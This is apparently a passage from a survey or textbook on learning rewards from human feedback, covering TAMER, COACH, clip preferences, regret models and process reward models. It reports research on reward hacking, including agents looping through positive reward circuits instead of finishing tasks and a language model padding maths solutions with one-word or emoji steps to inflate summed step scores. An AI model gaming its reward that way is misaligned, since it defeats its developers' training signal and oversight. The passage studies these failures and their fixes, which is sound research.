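Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. They took 19 reward models that people had already trained with TAMER and had a standard learning algorithm maximise each one at a range of discount factors. All 19 models at γ = 1, and 18 of them at γ = 0.99, led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed.

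With every model, the car performed far worse at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 but collected more predicted human reward per episode, so the algorithm was not failing to learn. At γ = 1, performance was typically good at first, then collapsed once the algorithm found something more rewarding than the goal.

These people had trained short-sighted agents and might have scored a far-sighted one differently. So in a second experiment, new trainers worked with agents that used the discount factor being tested. They taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The agent replanned about 40 times per step using the latest model of the trainer's scores, so it nearly always chose the best action according to that model. Any difference between groups should come from the discount factor and not from poor planning.

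Training ended once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The robot's success rate fell as γ rose. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, the rate of full success differed clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), less clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), and not significantly between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44). Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers, so the experiment can't show the exact γ at which success starts to fall.

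Trainers tried to adapt. All of them gave mostly positive reward at γ = 0, but most gave mostly negative reward at 0.99 and above. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Adapting rarely solved the problem, as 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who punished more than they rewarded. Within each group, the trainers whose agents never reached the water had the highest ratio of reward to punishment.

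### Removing the end of the task

If a far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the supply of reward, designers can make the task continue after the goal is reached. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment, changing only what happened when the robot reached the water. It now went back to the start, and the algorithm treated everything as one continuous run.

In the corridor example, the direct route now earns a point at every step forever, and no detour can match that. A trainer's general generosity also stops mattering, because adding a constant bonus to every score doesn't change the ranking of policies when the task never ends. In a task with episodes, the same bonus gives the agent a reason to put off the end of the episode.

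The change worked. Success became about equally common at every γ below 1 and was highest at 0.99. Performance was lower at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for endless tasks because the total reward can become infinite.

Far-sighted agents were also better at finding a new route when the best one was blocked. Knox and Stone took the successfully trained agents and put an obstacle on the best route, two cells from the goal. Nearly half of the agents trained at γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 steps, while none of those trained at γ = 0 or 0.7 did.

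| Discount factor γ | Trainers, task ending at the goal | Trainers, continuing task | Successful agents that got around the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 0.7 | 8 | 21 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 23 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 7 | 23 | 1 of 12 |

In another test, the agents started from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. A far-sighted agent can learn where the reward is and plan a new route to it, whereas a short-sighted agent learns only which action the trainer likes in each cell. Planning might eventually let an agent find better solutions than the trainer knows. However, the groups may have explored different amounts of the maze during training, which could explain part of the result from unfamiliar cells.

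The fix also depended on nearly perfect planning. In a larger task, an agent can't reconsider every state 40 times per step, so Knox and Stone tried a planner that looked only along possible paths from the robot's current position. Its median time to first reach the water was 250 steps, compared with 70 for the full planner. They suspect that the trainers' generosity was again the cause. Every state starts with a value of zero, and positive scores raise the value of places the robot has already visited, so the robot tends to stay near them.

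Weak planning could even help when the objective was bad. In a version of the maze that added a pit and ended the task at either the pit or the water, the weaker planner did better than the full one at γ = 0.99, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a goal for research.

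### Feedback that depends on what the agent did before

TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same score whatever the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For two rounds, the dog's behaviour was bad, mediocre or good. In the third round, its behaviour was always mediocre, avoiding the forbidden cells but taking a detour. Participants scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

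The average score for this step was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after mediocre behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People therefore rewarded or punished the same step depending on whether it was an improvement.

An action's advantage also depends on the agent's usual behaviour. A mediocre action has a positive advantage for a bad agent and a negative one for a good agent, and the advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which puts the trainer's score f where a policy-gradient update would normally have an estimated advantage:

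$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α sets the size of the update. If the trainer's scores equal the true advantages on average, COACH converges to a local optimum of the long-run discounted return. Each update uses only an immediate score, so the trainer must account for all later consequences when giving it.

The dog experiment supports the advantage only as a rough model of human feedback. When a dog always takes the mediocre step, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. If their feedback had matched the advantage, they would also have punished a dog that declined from good behaviour to mediocre more than one that had always been mediocre. On average they punished it less, though the difference was not statistically significant.

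MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the simpler ones but tended to forget them when the trainer moved on. In one case, the trainer taught the robot to stay still by giving it many rewards in quick succession, but when the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off. The single reward was a smaller score than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so TAMER lowered that estimate, which fell below the one for moving. COACH makes an action more probable after any positive score. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, and they reported no measured performance, so the comparison illustrates a way TAMER can fail but doesn't establish how often it does.

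COACH also has to match scores to actions. The robot version assumed a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. A later version for neural networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), used a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer.

### Reward as communication

Why do people keep giving scores that a reward-seeking agent can exploit? Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared two possibilities. People might use rewards as incentives, expecting the learner to seek more of them. Or they might use them as messages, expecting the learner to work out what the teacher wants. A learner of the second type treats each score as evidence about the teacher's target policy π*:

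$$P(\pi^*\mid \text{history})\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Praise makes policies that include the praised action more probable. There is nothing to collect, so a positive circuit does no harm.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to score every possible move of a dog on a small grid, where it had to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. The scores ran from −1, a mild electric shock, to 1, a few treats. For 36 people, the scores contained at least one loop of moves with a positive total, even when treats and punishments were weighed by that person's own judgement of which combinations a dog would accept. One six-step loop along the path and back through the garden earned an average of 1.2 points.

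These people's average score was −0.03, so they were not especially generous. Positive circuits can therefore arise without the general bias that Knox and Stone found. Many people rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one away from the house.

People might still correct such scores once they see a learner exploit them. In three further experiments, with 180 participants each, people taught learners that either maximised reward or inferred the teacher's intention. Nearly every type of learner learned to stay on the path, but only those that inferred the intention reliably went into the house. The others walked up and down the path collecting praise. Simulated teachers that used rewards as incentives could train all the learners, so the task itself was not too hard.

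The participants did not reduce the rewards that the learners were exploiting. In one experiment they gave somewhat larger rewards to the learners that could plan, which were the best at exploiting the rewards. The better a learner was at maximising reward, the less often it completed the task. Each session lasted only ten short rounds, and the learners were simulated, so people with more practice might adapt better.

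### Counting the future twice

A trainer who praises the first step of a good plan is already giving credit for its later results. If the agent then adds up all its future scores, it counts those results again. Suppose the trainer has perfect foresight and scores each action with the return G that follows it. The discounted sum of the scores is then

$$\sum_{j\ge0}\gamma^jG_{t+j}=\sum_{m\ge0}(m+1)\,\gamma^mR_{t+m+1}$$

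An immediate reward counts once, a reward one step later counts twice, and a reward three steps later counts four times. The agent therefore gains by delaying good results.

In the patch-or-fix example, the fix takes four actions and earns 3 points at the end. Suppose a neater fix takes two actions and earns 4. With γ = 1, a far-sighted reviewer scores every action of the slow fix at 3 and every action of the neat fix at 4. An agent that compares only the immediate scores chooses the neat fix, 4 to 3. An agent that adds up the scores chooses the slow fix, 12 to 8. The reviewer judged every action correctly, so the mistake comes only from the agent's longer optimisation horizon.

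Exact advantages don't have this problem, even though they also include the future. For any fixed policy π,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[R+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with V^π as the potential. The shaping terms cancel over time, so future rewards count only once and the best policy stays the same, as long as the agent uses the same γ. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses a related fact to prove that a version of COACH converges under advantage feedback. While the agent keeps to its current policy, the advantages of its later actions average to zero, so including them adds noise but doesn't change the average update. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the special case where the scores are the advantages of the best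 policy.

People's scores don't cancel in this way, because people praise the dog for walking towards the house but don't deduct the same amount when it turns around. Their standards also rise as the agent improves, so a model trained on a whole session mixes scores given against different baselines. The deductions then no longer match the earlier praise. A similar mismatch occurs when an algorithm reuses shaping rewards from an outdated potential.

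With live human scores, a short optimisation horizon can therefore be the more faithful choice, although it limits the agent to the trainer's foresight.

### Later work on live feedback

More recent systems use live scores in harder tasks and face the same shifting standards. One of them, GUIDE, treats a person's continuous score as a reward and trains a model to keep supplying scores after the person leaves. Because people's criteria change during a session and differ between people, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compares only scores given within a short time of each other and turns each pair into a preference for one moment over the other. If a trainer has become stricter over the past ten minutes, both scores in a pair are affected about equally, so the comparison is still useful. *Pref-GUIDE* then combines the models learned from several trainers into a consensus. However, a comparison doesn't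 show whether either moment deserved a positive score, so comparisons alone can't rule out positive circuits.

Other researchers have tried to get scores without asking for them. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that decodes a person's reactions to a robot from electrical brain signals and adds them to the robot's reward. Among the reported weights for this signal, 0.1 gave only gradual improvement, 0.4 gave moderate gains, and 0.7 gave the best final results. Robots trained with the signal succeeded much more often than those trained with only a sparse programmed reward, and often did nearly as well as those trained with a detailed one. The best weight may depend on the task and on how reliably the system decodes the brain signals.

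Trainers also need to know whether their feedback is working. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to this than to how agents learn from people. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained a virtual dog that improved according to a fixed script, whatever feedback it received. The participants tracked the dog's ability very accurately, but they all thought it was responding to their training and rated themselves above the middle of the scale as trainers.

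## Preferences between short clips

Live scoring requires a trainer the whole time the agent is learning, and the trainer's standards shift along the way. Someone comparing recorded clips sees only a small sample of the agent's behaviour and just has to say which of two clips is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train neural networks on harder tasks than earlier work with human feedback had attempted.

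Three processes run side by side. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the sum of predicted rewards. Meanwhile, a person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third process fits a neural network r̂, the reward model, to all the answers so far. The reward model scores every step, and the clip with the higher total is the likelier choice:

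$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and o and a are the agent's observations and actions. If one clip's total is 1 point higher, the person has a 73 per cent chance of choosing it, and if it is 3 points higher, the chance is 95 per cent. Fitting minimises a loss, the average of −log P̂ over the person's choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

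The judgement horizon is at most two seconds, but the optimisation horizon can be much longer because the agent adds up predicted rewards over a period much longer than a single clip.

The raters were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, which were harder, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

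Raters had to keep comparing clips during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys.

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames in place of clips on the robot tasks, but would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. That test used simulated raters, so human confusion can't explain the difference. With human raters, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time just to understand a short clip, while for longer clips their rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which rating time was still roughly proportional to length.

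### What a clip hides

The sum of the rewards in a two-second clip doesn't reflect whether the clip ends in a promising situation or a hopeless one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. The clip ends before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's sum, but most people would probably prefer that clip to the first.

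For example, suppose raters see two-step clips of the coding agent from the patch-or-fix example, and nothing is discounted. In one clip, the agent takes the first two steps of the fix. In another, it deletes the error logs it would need to find the cause, so only the patch is still possible. In a third, it patches the symptom and then waits. The first two clips contain no reward, and the third contains 1 point.

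| Clip | Reward inside the clip | Best reward still available | Shortfall from the best possible 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two steps of the fix | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Deleting the logs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patching, then waiting | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A rater who compares sums would be indifferent between starting the fix and deleting the logs, and would prefer the patch to both. These preferences need not mislead the agent, because another clip shows the last two steps of the fix and contains the 3 points. If raters consistently choose by sums, the reward model can learn where the points are, and a far-sighted agent can work out that the fix leads to them. Problems arise when raters consider what happens after the clip, because the formula wrongly treats their answers as comparisons of sums.

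### Two accounts of what raters do

Under the first account, called partial return, raters compare the sums of the rewards inside the clips, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available. In a task without randomness, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

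where V* is the best achievable value of a state. The last column of the table above shows this quantity. If the difference in regret takes the place of the difference in sums in the choice formula, a rater picks the first steps of the fix over either alternative with a probability of 88 per cent. Under partial return, the same rater would pick them over the patch only 27 per cent of the time.

In tasks with randomness, regret is the negative sum of the actions' advantages under the best policy. This removes luck from the judgement. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it has regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

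To test which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues had participants steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, a fatal collision with a sheep cost 50, and there were various small costs and bonuses. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the route that improved the van's prospects more.

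Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. Regret typically gave the option the person chose a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing, so neither regret nor partial return predicts individual choices well.

The difference mattered more for learning. Knox and colleagues divided the choices into sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set under both accounts and computed the best policy for it. The regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return when sets had about 18 to 90 choices, and both always did with about 180 or more. But this test favours partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data solely to help it. Without that data, partial return led to policies that were worse than moving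 at random.

The extra comparisons included routes that ended early. Partial return needs these because comparing clips of equal length doesn't reveal a constant bonus in every step's reward. The bonus raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choice stays the same, but it can give the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this by removing early endings from their tasks and replacing them with penalties that the agent had to learn.

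Interpreting choices as regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that raters know what the best behaviour would have been. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person watching a robot look for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A program that interprets this choice as regret, and has a correct map in which the grid doesn't wrap around, infers that the person sees a large reward on the left.

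Their alternative adds the rater's own estimate of the end state to the sum inside the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Because the program fits r and V together, the mistaken belief about the grid goes into V, and r still describes what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r recovers the person's preferences over whole futures, even when the person's beliefs are wrong. Their proof requires, among other things, that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually. This is hard to meet in tasks with irreversible mistakes, where foresight matters most.

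Researchers often test new methods with simulated raters, which tend to ignore what would happen after a clip ends. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows a common benchmark in making its error-prone raters "myopic", which here means that they give later steps in a clip more weight than earlier ones. They still give no weight to what would follow the clip. Good results with simulated raters therefore don't show that a method can handle people who look ahead.

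### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains why the method of Christiano and colleagues has worked so well even if people choose by regret. In that case, the fitting procedure learns the advantage of each action under the best policy, although its users believe they have learned a reward. This mistake is harmless if the advantage function is exact. The advantage function is then the same reward that potential-based shaping produces with the best possible potential, V*, so the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The discount factor γ therefore has no effect on which policy is best, and a short-sighted agent makes the same choices as a far-sighted one.

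A learned advantage function is never exact, however, and comparisons between equally long clips can't show whether all its scores are too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor to a goal and every step costs 1 point. A step towards the goal then has an advantage of 0. A step back has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and makes another necessary. If every learned score is 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. All predicted choices between equally long clips stay the same, but walking back and forth now earns 1 point per round trip. An agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum of its scores never finishes, while an agent that always takes the step with the highest immediate score still walks straight to the goal.

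This is a positive circuit like those that trapped far-sighted agents trained with live human rewards, but here it can arise even if the rater is not generous. The paper tested the explanation in 1,080 runs on small grids. If some loop of behaviour had a positive total score, the agent was biased towards avoiding the end of the episode, and if every loop had a negative total, the agent was biased towards ending it. Whether the bias did harm depended on whether the best policy ended the episode.

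Clips that continue past the end of an episode can reduce the problem. Each step after the goal has a fixed score of 0. In the corridor, suppose one three-step clip reaches the goal after one step and another takes three steps towards a distant goal. Both show perfect behaviour, so raters who choose by regret are indifferent between them. The inflated scores would give totals of 1.5 and 4.5, which contradicts the raters' answers, so fitting pushes the scores back towards the right level. In tests on 30 grids, adding such clips improved performance at every data size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. It also moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

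Taking the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem, skips the reinforcement-learning stage, and did better than every version that included that stage. The shorter optimisation horizon is therefore more faithful to what designers want in this case, provided that raters choose by regret. If they choose by partial return, the learned scores are ordinary rewards, and an agent that looks only at immediate scores will always patch instead of fixing.

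The paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons of single replies and then train the chatbot as if the conversation ended after each reply, which amounts to γ = 0 across turns. If the comparisons reflect only immediate reward, that choice is arbitrary and ignores the rest of the conversation. If they reflect advantage, γ makes no difference and the usual method is sound. But raters would then have to judge how each reply affects the rest of the conversation, which is difficult for users who rate an answer as soon as they read it.

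### Changing how raters choose

Designers can also try to make people choose in the way the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, revised April 2026) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game: displaying each route's partial return or regret next to it, training people to calculate one of the two, and changing only the wording of the question.

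| Change | Target | Did choices move towards the target? | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | partial return | yes | better |
| Display the number | regret | yes | better |
| Train raters | partial return | yes | worse |
| Train raters | regret | yes | better |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | partial return | yes | better |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | regret | no clear change | better |
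| Reword the question | partial return | slightly | better |
| Reword the question | regret | slightly, not significant | better |

About 40 people took part in each condition that tested the display, but only 9 or 10 in each of the others. The last column is based on comparing learning curves by eye.

Displaying the number shows that people can be influenced, but it isn't a practical remedy because computing the number requires the true reward. Training people doesn't require the true reward of the task they later judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return. They also had less room to improve, because people's choices fitted regret better without training than they fitted partial return with it.

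People also found regret more sensible than partial return. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained in regret in the original game rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those trained in partial return. Training people in partial return made their choices more consistent with the algorithm's assumption but produced a worse reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's inability to reveal some features of a reward function, such as its overall level.

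Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Wording can have unintended effects, as it did in a version of the game with random teleportation. There they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the outcome so far and the prospects. This wording moved choices significantly towards regret, which judges decisions and ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended target.

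Rewording the question takes no extra rater time, while training roughly doubled the length of a session. Judging by the fees and the study's pay rate of 15 dollars an hour, 50 comparisons took about half an hour with training and a quarter of an hour without. The researchers also had to discard the data of people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, which was 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment.

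### What better comparisons cost

Longer clips show more of an action's consequences, but raters can compare fewer of them in the same time. *SP3O* (2026) analyses this tradeoff for a fixed amount of viewing. If a rater watches 6,000 steps in total, clips of 25 steps give 120 comparisons and clips of 100 steps give 30. With γ = 0.99, a rater's mistake about the value of the end state keeps 78 per cent of its weight after 25 steps and 37 per cent after 100. Lengthening the clips therefore reduces the error from the rater's poor foresight but increases noise, so an intermediate length is best.

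Some of the benefit of longer clips comes from the algorithm and requires no extra work from raters. *PAWS* (2026) learned an advantage function from 500 comparisons of 64-step clips, then used it to train policies on segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. The success rate fell with each reduction in segment length, even though the human-style labels stayed the same.

Pairing clips from the same stage of a task can also help, since a late clip may otherwise look better than an early one merely because the task is nearly done. *STAIR* (2025) tries to do this, and had people check whether the paired clips came from the same stage. Its human tests still used clips of only one or two seconds.

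Another way to save time is to ask several questions about each pair. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raters compared robot videos on criteria they named themselves. For one task, 295 pairs yielded more than 1,477 judgements, and each judgement took about half as long as a single overall preference. On a table-setting task, the reward model trained on overall preferences gave a large reward near the end of an episode when the robot had completed nothing important. The model trained on separate criteria spread its rewards more sensibly over the task.

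Designers can also skip the reward model and learn a policy directly from the comparisons. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret account and use a standard result for agents that are rewarded for keeping their choices varied:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Here α sets how much weight variety gets. When this expression replaces the advantage in the choice formula, the clip whose actions are more probable under the policy becomes the more likely choice. Training then only has to fit the policy to the raters' choices. The overall level of the scores can't drift, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1.

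This method beat the main reward-learning alternative on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when it had one comparison for every two clips. It was also 1.6 times as fast when learning from images. But Hejna and colleagues generated the choices from regret, so the data matched the method's assumption by design. The experiment also used 10,000 comparisons, which would take a person 8 to 14 hours at 3 to 5 seconds each, and probably longer because the clips were 64 steps long. In a denser version, the program compared every pair among 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million comparisons.

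Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 real human choices, so they trained a model to predict the rater's answers and used it to label many more pairs. The results were mixed. The policy scored 109 on one set of recordings of a hopping robot, against 87 and 89 for two methods that learn a reward, but it scored 48 on one set for a walking robot, against 77 and 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking data may not follow the regret account, because a single rater labelled it by rules planned in advance. The method also requires designers to know how heavily raters discount the future, which Hejna and colleagues say would be hard to communicate in practice.

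## Step-by-step scores and critiques for language models

Language models write out their work, so a judge can score each step instead of comparing whole clips or answers. The judge may be a process reward model, a neural network trained to score steps, or a general-purpose language model that returns a number, with or without a written critique.

Judges don't all estimate the same thing. A score can stand for the correctness of the step, for the chance that the task will succeed after it, or for the change in that chance. Suppose a coding agent starts with a 40 per cent chance of success and takes four steps:

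| Step | Correctness | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty function | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Restates the task | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Deletes the error logs | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Restores the logs from a backup | 1 | 0.7 | +0.5 |

Restating the task achieves nothing, but it gets full marks for correctness and a high score for the chance of success. It scores zero only in the last column. The scores in that column add up to 0.3, the difference between the final and starting chances of success, so extra idle steps would not change the total.

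### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions to grade-school maths problems. A step counted as a major mistake if it was wrong, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. The researchers labelled the steps before the first major mistake correct, and labelled that step and every later one incorrect.

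They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. The second model estimates, at every step, the chance that the final answer will be right. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, though this may be specific to the dataset.

To train a policy on step scores, the paper treated each step as its own episode. The policy proposed 96 versions of the next step, the reward model picked one, and the policy continued from there. The policy later learned to imitate the chosen steps. This myopic training did not noticeably hurt accuracy. The policy got 12.9 per cent of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent for a policy that imitated whole solutions chosen by the outcome-trained reward model.

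Reasoning errors varied more. A policy trained only on final answers, with no human-written solutions to imitate, used faulty reasoning in 12.4 per cent of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8 per cent for the step-trained policy. But the step-trained policy had started by imitating human solutions. Another policy that started the same way and then trained on final answers reached 3.7 per cent when a reward model chose among its solutions, so the step scores can't account for the whole difference.

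Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. On 234 recent exam questions, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent when an outcome-trained reward model was used for scoring and 61.3 per cent when the most common answer was taken.

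The scores were used only to choose among solutions from a fixed model, which can't adapt to the judge's mistakes the way a model in training can.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so the Math-Shepherd method (Peiyi Wang et al., 2024) has a language model finish the solution several times from each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) used eight continuations per step and labelled a step correct if any of them reached the right answer.

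This rule is lenient. If each continuation has a 10 per cent chance of success, the step gets a positive label 57 per cent of the time, and at 25 per cent it gets one 90 per cent of the time. The label therefore means roughly that success is still possible, so a step that contributes nothing usually gets a positive label too. The method also requires a lot of computation for long tasks, since labelling a single 50-step run takes 400 continuations.

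A stricter rule compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels a step positive only if this relative progress passes a threshold. People checked 450 of its step labels and corrected 46, or about 10 per cent.

### Critiques by language models

A language-model judge reads a step, often with the task and a list of criteria, and outputs a score or preference. It needs neither human labels nor continuations. If it also writes its reasons, people can check what it is rewarding. However, the training methods in this section use only the score or preference, so the reasons help the designers but don't directly help the policy.

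Judges' agreement with people varies widely. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, human reviewers of 50 runs agreed with the judge on 84 per cent of steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers had tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. With the same instructions, it matched human labels 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

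### How adding up scores rewards padding

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. A solution with five steps that each score 0.9 totals 4.5, while a padded solution with twelve steps that each score 0.8 totals 9.6, although every step is worse. A reward for the right answer may not fix this. Gao and colleagues gave a right answer 5 points, with a weight of 1 on the step scores. At those weights, the five-step solution would earn 9.5 if it were right, and the padded one would still earn 9.6 if it were wrong.

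Gao and colleagues found this kind of padding in practice. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) that initially solved 24.9 per cent of a set of competition maths problems. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When they added scores from a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd labels, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data and then kept falling.

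The model had learned to write many tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution earned a return of 146. The reward model scored its opening steps above 0.9, even though steps such as "Solve" only name an action. It scored the later nonsense much lower, at 0.12 to 0.20, but a hundred steps at 0.15 still add 15 points, three times the reward for a right answer.

### Capping, cancelling and taking the minimum

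Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, "clip", subtracts a threshold η from each score r_k and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Good steps now earn nothing and poor steps lose points, so padding can never add to the total. The other repair, "delta", subtracts the next step's score:

$$r'_k=r_k-r_{k+1}$$

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets only the reward for the final answer. When training adds up the rewards from step k onwards, everything cancels except the score for step k (r_k) and the reward for the final answer. In effect, delta cuts the optimisation horizon for the step scores to one step and keeps the full horizon for the outcome.

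With both repairs, the small model reached 31.4 per cent, 0.9 points above training on final answers alone. Across the six models tested, the difference on the same problems ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. These figures are for each model's single most likely answer; when the models sampled answers at random, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. The repairs stopped the collapse, but the step scores added little to training on final answers alone.

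Simpler fixes are less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that applying a fixed penalty per step, or dividing each score by the number of steps, could still favour some kinds of repetition over a correct solution. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists a later variant in which a trained model estimates the bias and sets the length penalty for each step.

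Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum. In their method, PURE, a solution is only as good as its worst step, w:

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

The worst reasoning step and all the steps leading to it share the lowest score, and later steps get nothing. The scores came from a process reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. With the usual sum of scores instead, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average over five maths benchmarks was about 30 per cent, down from 39.5 per cent before training.

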